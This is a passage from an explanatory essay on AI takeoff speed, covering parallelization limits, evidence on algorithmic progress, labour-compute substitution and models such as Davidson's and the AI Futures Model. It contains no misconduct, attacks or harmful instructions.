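In Jones's equation, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor, however many there already are. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) calls this implausible. He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, building and testing improvements.

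Trammell therefore adds a quantity called parallelization technology, which is whatever lets researchers divide their work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. For the factory, it could be a simulator accurate enough to test many changes at once. For AI research, it could be software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Progress then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them in parallel. Trammell thinks researchers have usually been scarcer, and that this is why the historical data contain so little evidence about the other limit. Automation could make parallelization technology the scarcer of the two.

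Trammell gives two reasons why AI research has such a limit. First, some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make each one shorter. Second, a million AI researchers are useful only if they come up with different plans, learn from one another's results and combine what they find.

Trammell's model has three possible outcomes. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard models are right. If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than ordinary exponential growth requires, progress still accelerates, but less sharply. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but does not make it keep rising.

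A simplified version of this model fits into Jones's equation:

growth rate of A = θ · min(L, P)^λ · A^(−β)

Here P is the largest amount of research labour that the company can use at once, and min(L, P) is the smaller of L and P. Suppose L grows in proportion to efficiency A, as in the standard model, while P grows in proportion to A^φ. The exponent φ (phi) measures how strongly better algorithms raise P. Once P is smaller than L, progress accelerates only if φ is greater than β/λ, which equals 1/*r*.

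In the earlier example with *r* = 2 and λ = 1, efficiency becomes infinite after two years. With the limit applied from the start, this takes four years if φ is 0.75. Growth stays steady if φ is 0.5 and slows if φ is lower. So an *r* above 1 is necessary for acceleration in this model but no longer sufficient. Trammell makes the same point about the historical estimates. If algorithms had improved more slowly than research inputs grew, that would still be evidence against an explosion, but their faster improvement does not establish that one would occur.

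When the limit takes effect matters as much as φ. Suppose the company could at first use ten times as much research labour as it has, and φ is 0.5. The limit then takes effect only when efficiency has risen a hundredfold, after 1.8 of the two years. By then research is going ten times as fast as at the start and efficiency is doubling every 25 days, a pace that continues. Such a limit would rule out singular growth but hardly slow the takeoff.

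On the other hand, the company might reach the limit on the first day of full automation. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas these companies employ thousands of people. Nobody has seen how AI research responds to a thousandfold increase in labour, so any λ estimated from human research would have to be extrapolated to that scale. Trammell expects automated researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and share code and experiment logs. This could bring a large but limited one-time increase in how many can work together.

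A company can also avoid part of the limit by running fewer AI researchers at higher speed. Suppose λ is 0.5 and its chips can run a hundred AI researchers at human speed, which together achieve ten times as much as one such researcher. If the same chips could instead run ten researchers at ten times human speed, they would achieve 32 times as much as that one researcher, and a single researcher at a hundred times human speed would achieve a hundred times as much. So the worse research parallelizes, the more a company gains from speed. However, chips limit how fast a single copy of a model can run, and faster thinking does not shorten the experiments.

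Another reply is that λ may be higher for AI than for people. When a field grows, newcomers may be less able on average than the people already there, which makes extra labour look less useful than it is. Copies of the same AI system do not get worse as their number rises, but they share the same blind spots. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins would have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr, but expects developers to make AI teams more diverse than human ones in time. AI systems may eventually also pass their internal states directly to one another instead of writing messages, which would ease coordination and leave the length of experiments as the main limit.

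None of these replies settles the size of the effect, because no one has measured φ. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up nanoGPT training, and comparing their progress over a fixed time. Fixing the time helps separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem. Existing experiments don't make this full comparison. Prime Intellect used only two agents, so its results cannot show how much a hundred or a thousand would have added.

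The longer paper behind Trammell's report suggests a second test that needs no new agents. Researchers could check whether past improvements to the same training code work separately or only together. If they work separately, people could have found them at the same time; otherwise, people probably had to find them in sequence.

### Taking a language model apart

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT came closest to this second test in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. They started with a 3.6-million-parameter version of the modern transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to predict text equally well.

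Most components made a modest difference. A newer activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) made training 1.17 times as efficient, and a newer way of encoding each word's position made it 1.44 times as efficient. The factor was 1.87 for moving the step that keeps the model's internal numbers in a stable range, and 1.67 for a better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. Different schedules for the size of those adjustments changed efficiency by less than 5 percent.

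Then they replaced several components together. If the separate gains multiplied, as most estimates of algorithmic progress assume, undoing four kinds of change at once should have made training 3.55 times less efficient. The measured factor was 1.33. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modelling before transformers. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a factor of 21.7, but the measured factor was 7.9, or about two-thirds of the predicted doublings. The size of the shortfall depends on the method. When they compared individual training runs instead of curves fitted to many runs, the measured factor rose from 1.33 to 2.7 for the four changes and fell from 7.9 to 5.9 for the LSTM comparison.

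Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall with an analogy. A Model T engine might perform far worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the rest of the modern car was not designed for it. Anyone who judged the modern engine by that comparison would overestimate how much better it is.

The same pattern could mean that some discoveries help only in combination. Suppose an old design has an efficiency of 1, a new one with two changed parts has 1.3, and a design with only one of the changes has 0.8. Removing either part from the new design makes it about 1.6 times less efficient, so multiplying the two effects suggests a combined gain of about 2.6 times, twice the real gain. But a researcher who added just one part to the old design would have made it worse and probably given up. The experiments removed parts from a modern model, so they do not show how each part would have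 performed as the first addition to an old one. In practice, AI developers adopted these changes at different times over several years, so most of them must have been useful without the full set. The interactions are a reason to discount totals built from separately measured gains, but they are not evidence that AI research generally has to proceed in strict sequence.

### Gains that grow with scale

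Scale mattered much more than interactions between small changes. When Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one that needed more compute. In their fitted curves, the transformer's advantage more than doubled with each tenfold increase in compute. Extrapolated to the compute used for notable models of 2023, the efficiency gain from switching from LSTMs to early transformers was 352-fold.

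The other large gain came from correcting a formula for dividing extra compute between a larger model and more training text. OpenAI researchers published the formula in 2020, and it favoured larger models too strongly. In 2022 a DeepMind team showed that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. At 2023 scale, this correction raised efficiency by a further factor of 3.7. The other innovations in the reconstruction together contributed a factor of only 2.6. Efficiency rose about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of that rise, measured in doublings.

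These totals are much less certain than the results of the small experiments behind them, because the models of 2023 used tens of thousands of times as much compute as the study's largest runs. If the difference between the two curves' slopes changed by up to 25 percent in either direction, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still matched the measured results at one point. The scale-dependent changes account for most of the progress throughout that range. But few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better tuning of them could narrow the gap.

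An earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), found instead that new algorithms had a negligible effect on how quickly performance improves with scale. It fitted statistical models to published results and estimated that efficiency had risen 22,000-fold over the same years. But training compute grew steadily over those years, so it is hard to tell from published results whether an algorithm did better because it was newer or because its developers used more compute. Controlled experiments can separate the two explanations, so Gundlach and colleagues have the stronger evidence that the effect exists, although their small models are a poor basis for estimating its exact size.

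If progress depends on scale in this way, smooth models that hold chips fixed probably overestimate the speed of takeoff. The gain from the transformer was a factor of about 77 with the compute typical of 2017 and at least 352 with that of 2023. This increase required no new discovery, because it came from companies training larger models, but estimates of *r* from the leading models count it as research progress. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the findings as yearly progress of 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold for the largest models. If the research effort was the same, an *r* of 1.4 measured on the largest models would correspond to about 0.6 at small scale.

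A company during a takeoff, though, would have a large fixed supply of chips, so it would get the full benefit of a new architecture as soon as it had found and trained one. The right correction to *r* is therefore somewhere between zero and the whole difference. Progress would also be less even than in the smooth models. If compute had been constant at its 2023 level, most of the reconstructed gains would have arrived in two jumps, one with the transformer and one with the corrected formula.

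Estimates of *r* are even more doubtful because measured efficiency growth depends on the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models that all use the same modern design. The models' efficiency appears to grow by 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but it does not grow when measured against an ordinary transformer.

Scale-dependent gains also make discoveries harder to recognise. An idea that helps only in large training runs may look useless in the small experiments where researchers first try it. A thousand AI researchers limited to small experiments could therefore all reject an idea as important as the transformer.

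### Fitting improvements into one system

Improvements that different people find separately still have to work together in the same training run. The nanoGPT speedrun shows that many can. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists a dozen techniques that contestants had combined by July 2025, when training took about three minutes. Over the next three months, they cut the time to two minutes and 20 seconds with further changes. The changes that Karpathy's agent found also worked together.

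Adding an improvement can mean adjusting what is already there. In May 2026 three students in a Yale class cut the record by 0.6 seconds, to 81.2 seconds, after dozens of failed experiments. According to their account, *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), their new component saved time because it let them shorten the training schedule by 30 steps. A hobbyist's blog post, *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32j* (2026), describes a simpler case. The hobbyist had tested one change to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and another to weight decay, which keeps the parameters small. Each test kept the other setting at its old value. The two settings interact strongly, so the separate results were a poor guide to the combined effect of both changes.

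Some improvements can't be used together. One technique might need the model's internal numbers in a certain format, while another saves time by always storing them in a different one. The company then has to give up one of the two or find a way to combine them, which is itself a research problem.

Combining results can take longer than finding them. Suppose the hundred teams make all twelve independent discoveries in one month, and adding each discovery to the main system and retesting everything takes three days. Adding them one after another takes 36 days. The teams could instead merge the discoveries in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on, finishing in four rounds, or 12 days. This works only if the merged changes still help when combined with the others in the next round.

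It is not known how much time AI companies spend on such work. METR warns that a model with 124 million parameters probably behaves very differently from one with more than 100 billion, and that the speedrun's record contains only ideas that worked. The post *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, from the team behind the MIT study, describes the speedrun as useful for studying algorithmic progress but raises similar concerns. The speedrun misses effects that depend on scale, and some entries exploit the benchmark's rules. Contestants can also retest the whole system in minutes, whereas a company would need weeks or months to repeat a full training run.

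### Prerequisites in the history of science

People often make the same discovery independently at about the same time. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases, including calculus and natural selection. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876. Between 1970 and the mid-1980s, several researchers separately worked out backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks.

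Such coincidences would be surprising if a discovery could come at any time. They are easier to explain if each discovery becomes possible only once its prerequisites are in place, after which several people can make it. In those cases, more researchers would mostly have produced more duplicates. But a list of coincidences leaves out discoveries that people could have made decades earlier but overlooked, and more researchers would have made those sooner. The list is therefore evidence that discoveries have prerequisites, but it doesn't show how often missing prerequisites held research back.

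Prerequisites also take time to learn. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), Benjamin Jones found that American inventors were getting their first patents at a later age, specialising more narrowly and working in larger teams. His explanation is that each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new. This burden should be much lighter for AI, because a developer can train a system once and copy it. If part of the historical rise in the difficulty of research came from the time people spend learning, estimates based on human research understate how fast takeoff would be.

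Patent citations roughly show which inventions build on which. In *Innovation network* (2016), Daron Acemoglu, Ufuk Akcigit and William Kerr traced citations among 1.8 million American patents and found that when patenting grew in one field, it later tended to grow in the fields that had drawn on it in the past. In *The dual frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones found that 61 percent of American patents link back to a scientific article through a series of citations, and that connected patents and articles are typically two to four steps apart. Both results fit a branching network better than a strict chain or full independence. However, a citation is weak evidence of a prerequisite, because inventors also cite work they could have done without.

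The transformer's history follows the same pattern. The 2017 design relied on attention, a method researchers introduced for translation in 2014 that lets a network relate distant words to each other. It also used residual connections, which came from image recognition in 2015, the Adam optimizer from 2014 and a normalization method from 2016. Different groups had developed these in parallel, mostly for other purposes. Once the transformer existed, many groups could improve its parts at the same time.

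### Which assumption fits AI research best

A branching network best describes this record. Most of the time the network is wide, with dozens of small improvements available. Occasionally it narrows to a single discovery, such as the transformer, on which much of the later work depends. The joint payoffs in the data depend mainly on scale and are largest for those rare discoveries.

Models that assume discoveries are independent are therefore likely to predict too fast a takeoff, especially when they apply a λ from human research to a workforce thousands of times larger. Models with a strict chain are likely to predict too slow a takeoff if researchers could have started on later discoveries early. The *AI 2027* forecast is less sequential than its row of milestones suggests. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that thirty times as many workers would triple the speed of research, which corresponds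 to a λ of about 0.32, close to the 0.30 for a hundred teams working on four chains of three discoveries.

The most important unknown is the length of the longest chain of discoveries in which each depends on the one before. Suppose a takeoff needs a chain of five discoveries as fundamental as the transformer. If researchers must complete a three-month training run to confirm each discovery before they can build on it, the chain will take at least fifteen months, however many AI researchers there are and however fast they think. If a one-week experiment is enough, the minimum is five weeks. We cannot tell from public records which figure is closer, because the records rarely include failures and the leading companies keep many of their recent discoveries secret.

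## Parts of research that AI speeds up unequally

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 days' worth of the work a hundred times faster while people do the rest at their usual pace. The project then takes 10.9 days, which is about nine times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than ten times faster. A model with a single quantity called "research effort" leaves out this limit, and it will predict too fast a takeoff if some parts of research are hard to automate.

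The calculation assumes, though, that every project keeps the same mix of work. When code becomes cheap, researchers use more of it, for instance by testing more variants of an idea. In a note on how much AI speeds up individual researchers, METR (2026) used a more forgiving formula, which economists call Cobb-Douglas:

research output = (code)^s × (other work)^(1−s)

Here s is the share of researchers' time spent coding. If they spend half their time on it and AI lets them produce eight times as much code, output rises by a factor of √8, or 2.8. With a fixed mix of work, it would rise by a factor of only 1.8. In the opening example, the formula gives a speedup of 63, compared with nine for a fixed mix. The results differ only because of the assumption about how well extra code can make up for a shortage of everything else.

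### Labour and experimental compute

The same assumption matters even more for the two main inputs to AI research, labour (human or AI) and experimental compute. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* simulates a takeoff in which AI labour grows in proportion to the level of software while experimental compute stays constant. Whether such a takeoff can keep accelerating depends on how well labour can substitute for experiments.

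Economists describe this with a constant-elasticity production function:

R = [a·L^ρ + (1−a)·E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is research effort, L is labour and E is experimental compute, all measured relative to their starting levels. The weight *a* sets the initial importance of labour. The exponent ρ (rho) determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labour, a company that minimises costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ percent. When σ is 0, research uses labour and compute in fixed proportions, as in the opening calculation. When σ is 1, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. The inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

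The table shows how much faster research goes if labour grows and compute stays fixed, with equal initial weights on the two inputs.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

To see how this affects acceleration, one can replace labour with R in Jones's equation and let L grow in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. A 1 percent rise in labour then raises research effort by less than 1 percent. This percentage increase, the elasticity, starts at *a* and, if σ is below 1, shrinks towards zero as labour becomes plentiful. Progress accelerates only while the elasticity is greater than 1/*r*.

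If *r* is 3, which is within the range Eth and Davidson gave before allowing for experimental compute, progress accelerates only while the elasticity is above one-third. With a σ of 0.5, the acceleration ends once labour has doubled. With a σ of 0.8 it ends once labour has grown 16-fold, and with 0.9 once it has grown 512-fold. If σ is 1, the elasticity stays at one-half and the acceleration never ends. So with fixed compute, any σ below 1 eventually stops the acceleration, but if σ is close enough to 1, software may have improved several hundredfold by then.

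An acceleration can last a long time and still be weak. When σ is 0.8 and λ is 1, the growth rate of efficiency peaks at only 25 percent above its starting level. If research needed no experiments, the growth rate at the same point would be more than six times its starting level.

In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from data on leading AI companies. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers, so changes in how much of each the companies used should show how easily one can replace the other. Labour and compute appeared to be substitutes when Whitfill and Wu counted all experimental compute alike, but strong complements when they measured compute relative to the size of the largest models, on the assumption that useful experiments have to grow with those models. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

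Ho and Whitfill have since argued, in the article on the need for experiments, that historical data of this kind will not settle the debate. A direct test could give some research teams ten times the labour, others ten times the compute, and others both, then compare their progress on the same problems. The test would have to be large, because ordinary variation between teams could easily hide the effect of σ. In the table, ten times the labour produces a speedup of 2.7 if σ is 0.8 and 3.2 if it is 1. With a thousand times the labour, the gap is wider, with speedups of 8 and 32.

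A test on today's projects might also understate σ, because companies choose projects that suit the inputs they have. Eli Lifland writes in the AI Futures Project's account of its model that a company with vast amounts of AI labour could turn to research that needs fewer experiments. He gives this as one reason to expect a somewhat faster takeoff than the model produces.

Cunningham and colleagues list other inputs that could run short besides experimental compute: human labour (if AI lacks research taste), the compute that runs the AI researchers, high-quality data, and compute for training. They cite evidence both for and against a data shortage, since much past algorithmic progress seems to have reduced the data needed as well as the compute.

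The distinction between labour and overall progress also matters when interpreting reported speedups. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues stressed that speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. In a Cobb-Douglas model that weights labour and compute equally, a company with fixed compute would need 2.9 times as much labour to make progress 1.7 times as fast.

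### Davidson's task-automation model

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy was an early attempt to model unequal automation in detail. Davidson assumed that some very large amount of compute would have been enough to train a human-level AI with 2020 algorithms, if experts had had a few years to experiment with that much compute. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed, so the model multiplies actual training compute by software efficiency to get "effective compute".

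The report divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks, each of which AI can perform once effective compute passes a certain level. According to the AI Futures Project's summary, the model calculates total research input from the share of tasks automated and the compute available for experiments and for running AI workers. It then uses a growth equation like Jones's to estimate how much that input improves software. Better software raises effective compute, which lets AI automate more tasks.

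The length of takeoff therefore depends on how much more effective compute it takes to automate all cognitive tasks than to automate the first 20 percent. Suppose the gap is a factor of 10,000 and AI masters the tasks at an even pace, so that each tenfold rise in effective compute adds another 20 percent of them. If AI labour is plentiful and research follows a fixed recipe, the people who used to do the automated tasks can move to the remaining ones. Research then speeds up by a factor of 1/(1−f), where f is the share automated:

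| Share of tasks automated | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.7 |
| 60% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 95% | 20 |

Most of the speedup comes from automating the last few tasks. Research only doubles in speed as the share of automated tasks rises from 20 to 60 percent, so a forecaster who extrapolates from that gain may underestimate the effect of automating the remaining 40 percent. A forecaster could also overestimate the speedup, because a few tasks that AI can't do at all would keep it from ever getting large.

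Davidson usually measured takeoff by tasks in the whole economy, and expected AI to automate its own research sooner. By the time AI could automate 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks, it would be doing a larger share of AI research, and progress would already be faster. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson also measured takeoff from 20 to 100 percent of AI research. This gave about a 10 percent chance that takeoff would last less than a year, about 30 percent for less than three years, and about 70 percent for less than ten years. Takeoff was slower on this measure than on the economy-wide one. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* points out that "can automate" here means only that AI is intelligent enough for the task, and companies would still have to adapt it to each job.

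The model placed every task on one scale of effective compute. This avoided the need to judge particular skills, but it also treated choosing a good experiment as the same kind of task as programming one, only further along the scale. Later modellers disagreed about whether to keep that simplification. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) still merges research taste with software engineering. For that reason, its author regards it as a model of when AI research becomes automated, not of the takeoff afterwards.

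### Coding and taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model separates coding from research taste because they have different limits. Faster coding lets a company set up experiments sooner. Better research taste lets it learn more from each experiment, which still helps when compute is scarce.

The model represents coding as a list of tasks that AI masters one after another as effective compute grows. The tasks are strong complements, with a σ of about one-third in the original settings, so a few tasks that only people can do limit total coding output. Adding coders in parallel also brings diminishing returns, with a λ of about 0.5. A constant-elasticity function then combines coding labour with experimental compute to give experiment throughput, or how many useful experiments the company completes.

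The original σ between coding labour and compute was about 0.87, which makes them mild complements. The forecasters' estimate of how much faster research would go with unlimited coding labour shows why this setting matters. Their 90 percent interval ran from twice as fast to about 200 times as fast, so fully automating coding might only double the pace of research, or it might be enough by itself for an extremely fast takeoff.

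Research taste enters differently:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Taste multiplies throughput, so doubling taste doubles research effort, however scarce compute is. In the original settings, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of a median one, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. The company's taste is the average across its researchers. AI first replaces the researchers with the least taste, which raises the average slowly. Once AI surpasses every researcher, the average rises as fast as the AI's own taste.

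This multiplication lets the model produce a rapid takeoff with fixed compute. Compute eventually limits the gains from faster coding, but taste has no comparable limit until it approaches a ceiling far above the human range. The assumption is reasonable for moderate improvements, since a researcher who needs half as many experiments to reach an answer has effectively doubled the company's compute. It is much more speculative for very large improvements. Taste nine standard deviations above the median would give a factor of about 45, and no human researcher is near that level. Some questions may also require a minimum number of experiments, however well researchers choose them.

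The model has also changed since 2025. It originally set the point at which coding is fully automated by extrapolating the length of software tasks that AI could complete, but nobody could say what length would correspond to replacing a company's engineers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two alternatives based on the growth of AI companies' revenue and the growth in how much AI speeds up their engineers, and they prefer the second. These changes affect when takeoff starts more than how the model works afterwards.

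### Measuring research taste

When the model came out, estimates of AI's research taste relied almost entirely on surveys and intuition. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of it in the units the model uses. The test has eight research tasks, each with a fixed problem. The AI system being tested designs experiments and draws conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same for every system, runs the experiments. The system can use up to 40 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. If it matches a human expert's score using half as much experimental compute as the expert, it has twice the expert's experimental taste.

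The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 compared with the best expert attempt on each task, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the multiplier of leading models had doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before then. The models' final scores showed no such change in trend. The two measures can diverge if experts' progress flattens out as they use more compute, because experts would then need much more compute to score slightly higher. A forecaster who extrapolates the multiplier will therefore predict a much faster takeoff than one who extrapolates the scores.

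TasteVal doesn't test the choice of problem, which AI does less well. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals from 1 to 5 and report their confidence. They derived 92 preferences between pairs of proposals from the scores given with strong confidence, and estimated that another human researcher would agree with these preferences 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This kind of test can't detect judgement better than the human raters' own, because a model with better judgement would also disagree with them.

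*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures research taste without raters by giving AI systems the literature as it stood in 2025 and comparing their proposals with work published in 2026. The systems matched human research communities on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Matching published work is an imperfect measure of taste, because researchers also follow fashions. Even so, the results suggest that a single number for taste hides large differences between AI's ability to decide what to study and its ability to design the next experiment.

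### From a small experiment to real value

*AI Takeoff* (Bodkin, 2026) builds those differences into a model derived from the AI Futures Project's November update. Research in this model has three steps. First, experiments produce an improvement at small scale. The company then runs the best result at large scale, where only a share of the gain, called "transfer", survives. Finally, the improvement in the measured score has to correspond to real value, such as a model that is better at useful work. Bodkin calls this correspondence "validity".

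If a change improves a small model by 10 percent, half of that gain transfers, and 60 percent of what remains is real, the company ends up with a 3 percent improvement. Doubling the small-scale gain would double the final improvement only if the two fractions stayed the same. A more intense search for higher scores may find more tricks that raise the score without making the model better, which would reduce the share of the gain that is real.

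Research taste includes judging transfer (whether a small-scale result will hold up in a large training run) and judging validity (whether a better score means a better model). AI can practise judging transfer much more, because a large training run shows whether the result held up, and that outcome can serve as a training signal. Validity takes longer to establish and often requires people to use the model for real work. Bodkin therefore assumes that, for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, AI's judgement of transfer improves by 3 standard deviations, as in the AI Futures Model, while its judgement of validity improves by only 0.5.

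With that difference, the model predicts AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in February 2029. If validity also improves by 3 standard deviations a year, the date moves 20 months earlier, to June 2027, close to the AI Futures Project's median of July 2027. If each standard deviation is a 1.5-fold improvement, as in the original AI Futures Model, changing this one assumption means that judgement of validity gets 3.5 times better in a year instead of 1.2 times.

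Nobody has measured either rate, and Bodkin chose 0.5 to represent an argument that such judgement is hard to train, so the forecast is more useful as a test of how much that argument matters than as a prediction. It may understate the delay. A "year of progress at the 2025 pace" takes only three months when research runs four times as fast, so in this model every other speedup also makes AI learn about validity sooner. If that learning depends on watching how products perform over months of use, it would not speed up with the research.

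The model includes some of the human work that remains. Researchers divide their time between implementing ideas, judging experiments and overseeing agents. Compute in the model grows by about 180 percent a year regardless of AI progress, so takeoff is faster than it would be with fixed compute.

### How a growth spurt ends

An uneven speedup can also produce a growth spurt. Cunningham and colleagues derive this from their algorithm with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two parts, each part's cost is the inverse of its efficiency, and overall efficiency A follows from:

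1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose AI improves A₂ but not A₁. A 1 percent improvement in A₂ saves 1 percent of that part's compute, so overall efficiency rises by q percent, where q is the part's share of total compute:

q = A₁/(A₁ + A₂)

As A₂ improves, the part uses less compute and its share of the total shrinks. Differentiating shows that q falls by (1−q) percent for each 1 percent rise in A₂. Improvements to A₂ therefore count for less and less, and this has to be set against whatever feedback AI provides. Let *b* be the direct effect of A₂ on its own rate of improvement, and let *k* be the effect of overall efficiency on that rate, through better AI. Overall efficiency accelerates only if:

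b + k·q − (1−q) > 1

Suppose an algorithm uses 100 units of compute, 90 of them in the part that AI can improve, and let *b* be 0.6 and *k* be 1. The left side of the condition starts at 0.6 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.4, so progress accelerates. It keeps accelerating until the part's share falls to 70 percent, when the left side equals 1. The part then uses about 23 units and the whole algorithm about 33, so efficiency has tripled. After that, efficiency grows more slowly, and it can never rise more than tenfold because the other part always uses 10 units.

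Anyone who measured the elasticities at the start and assumed they were constant would leave out the −(1−q) term and calculate 1.5, which implies permanent acceleration. The early data would seem to confirm this. The equation for A is a constant-elasticity function with σ = 0.5, so the spurt ends for the same reason that fixed compute ends an acceleration when labour and compute are complements. The spurt would also end if AI ran out of problems it could solve, as in the tier models, but here it ends even if AI can keep improving its part of the research indefinitely.

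Rapid progress can resume if AI learns to improve the other part. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a finished model run faster, and least in designing new architectures. Companies could check whether progress is about to stall by recording which kinds of algorithm AI is improving and how much compute each still uses.

### Narrow and broad ability

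So far, "better AI" has meant AI that is better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues call this narrow capability, and distinguish it from the broad capability that makes AI useful in the wider economy. Narrow capability can grow faster than broad capability because only narrow capability is part of the feedback loop.

Whether broad capability also accelerates depends on how strongly it responds to better algorithms and whether that response weakens. Suppose the research loop has a total feedback of 1.2, so algorithms improve at an accelerating rate, and a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency at first raises broad capability by 0.5 percent. If this response shrinks by 0.3 percent for every 1 percent gain in efficiency, we subtract 0.3 from the total feedback, which leaves 0.9. Broad capability then keeps improving, but at a falling rate, and lags further and further behind algorithmic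 efficiency.

One reason to expect a weakening response is that computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, and scaling up current methods may let them beat people at algorithm design too. Other work may depend on data that AI companies don't have. Bodkin cites the writer Tom Reed, who argues that most of the data needed for superintelligence outside coding will appear only as companies deploy AI throughout the economy. If so, an AI could be superhuman at AI research but still a poor lawyer or factory manager.

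Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is less sharp than this. A narrow acceleration would probably cover most tasks whose answers are easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming, and gains there could later spread to other tasks. The distinction still weakens forecasts that treat everything up to general superintelligence as a single takeoff. *AI 2027* forecast that the stage from AI research to all other cognitive work would take about two months, which assumes that skill at research carries over quickly.

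### More tasks or more workers

AI also has to get better at research in two respects at once, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* derives a separate condition for each. Let A be the general level of AI technology. As it rises, both improve at constant rates:

share of tasks that only people can do = A^(−μ)

AI research output per unit of compute = c·A^η

Here μ (mu) and η (eta) measure how fast AI's range and its efficiency grow, and *c* is a constant. The tasks are complements with an elasticity of substitution σ. With fixed compute and a fixed number of people, self-sustaining acceleration requires both:

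λη > β and λμ > (1−σ)β

If only efficiency improves, AI does more and more work on the tasks it can already do, but the company ends up waiting for people to do the rest, as in the opening example. If only the range of tasks AI can do grows, the company has to spread the same chips, and the same total amount of AI labour, over more tasks.

With λ = 1, β = 0.5 and the paper's σ of 0.61, each doubling of technology has to raise output per unit of compute by at least 41 percent and shrink the human-only share by about 13 percent. If tasks were done in fixed proportions, that share would have to shrink by 29 percent. The human-only share approaches zero without reaching it, so AI never automates all research in this model, but progress can still accelerate without limit. A forecaster therefore needs to predict only whether the human share is shrinking fast enough, not when research will be fully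 automated.

In the paper's simulations, both conditions held in 49 percent of cases, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent. "Compute" in this model means only the chips that run AI researchers, so a lack of compute never limits experiments. If experimental compute is a strong complement to labour, the true probability of acceleration with fixed hardware is lower.

### Can AI check its own research?

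The number of parts of research that stay slow depends largely on how many have results that AI can check for itself. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel believes that AI can check the results of most of the work. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, November 2026), he gives this as a main reason for expecting superintelligence by 2030.

The argument starts from mathematics, where a computer can check a proof and where AI has recently solved hundreds of important problems, including a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Toby Ord had objected that there was very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem without being able to do either. That inability may still be a serious limitation in mathematics, where people mainly want understanding, but AI companies want a training method that works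 better, whether or not anyone can explain why. Trying thousands of well-defined ideas would be tedious and mostly pointless in mathematics, but it could be enormously valuable in AI research.

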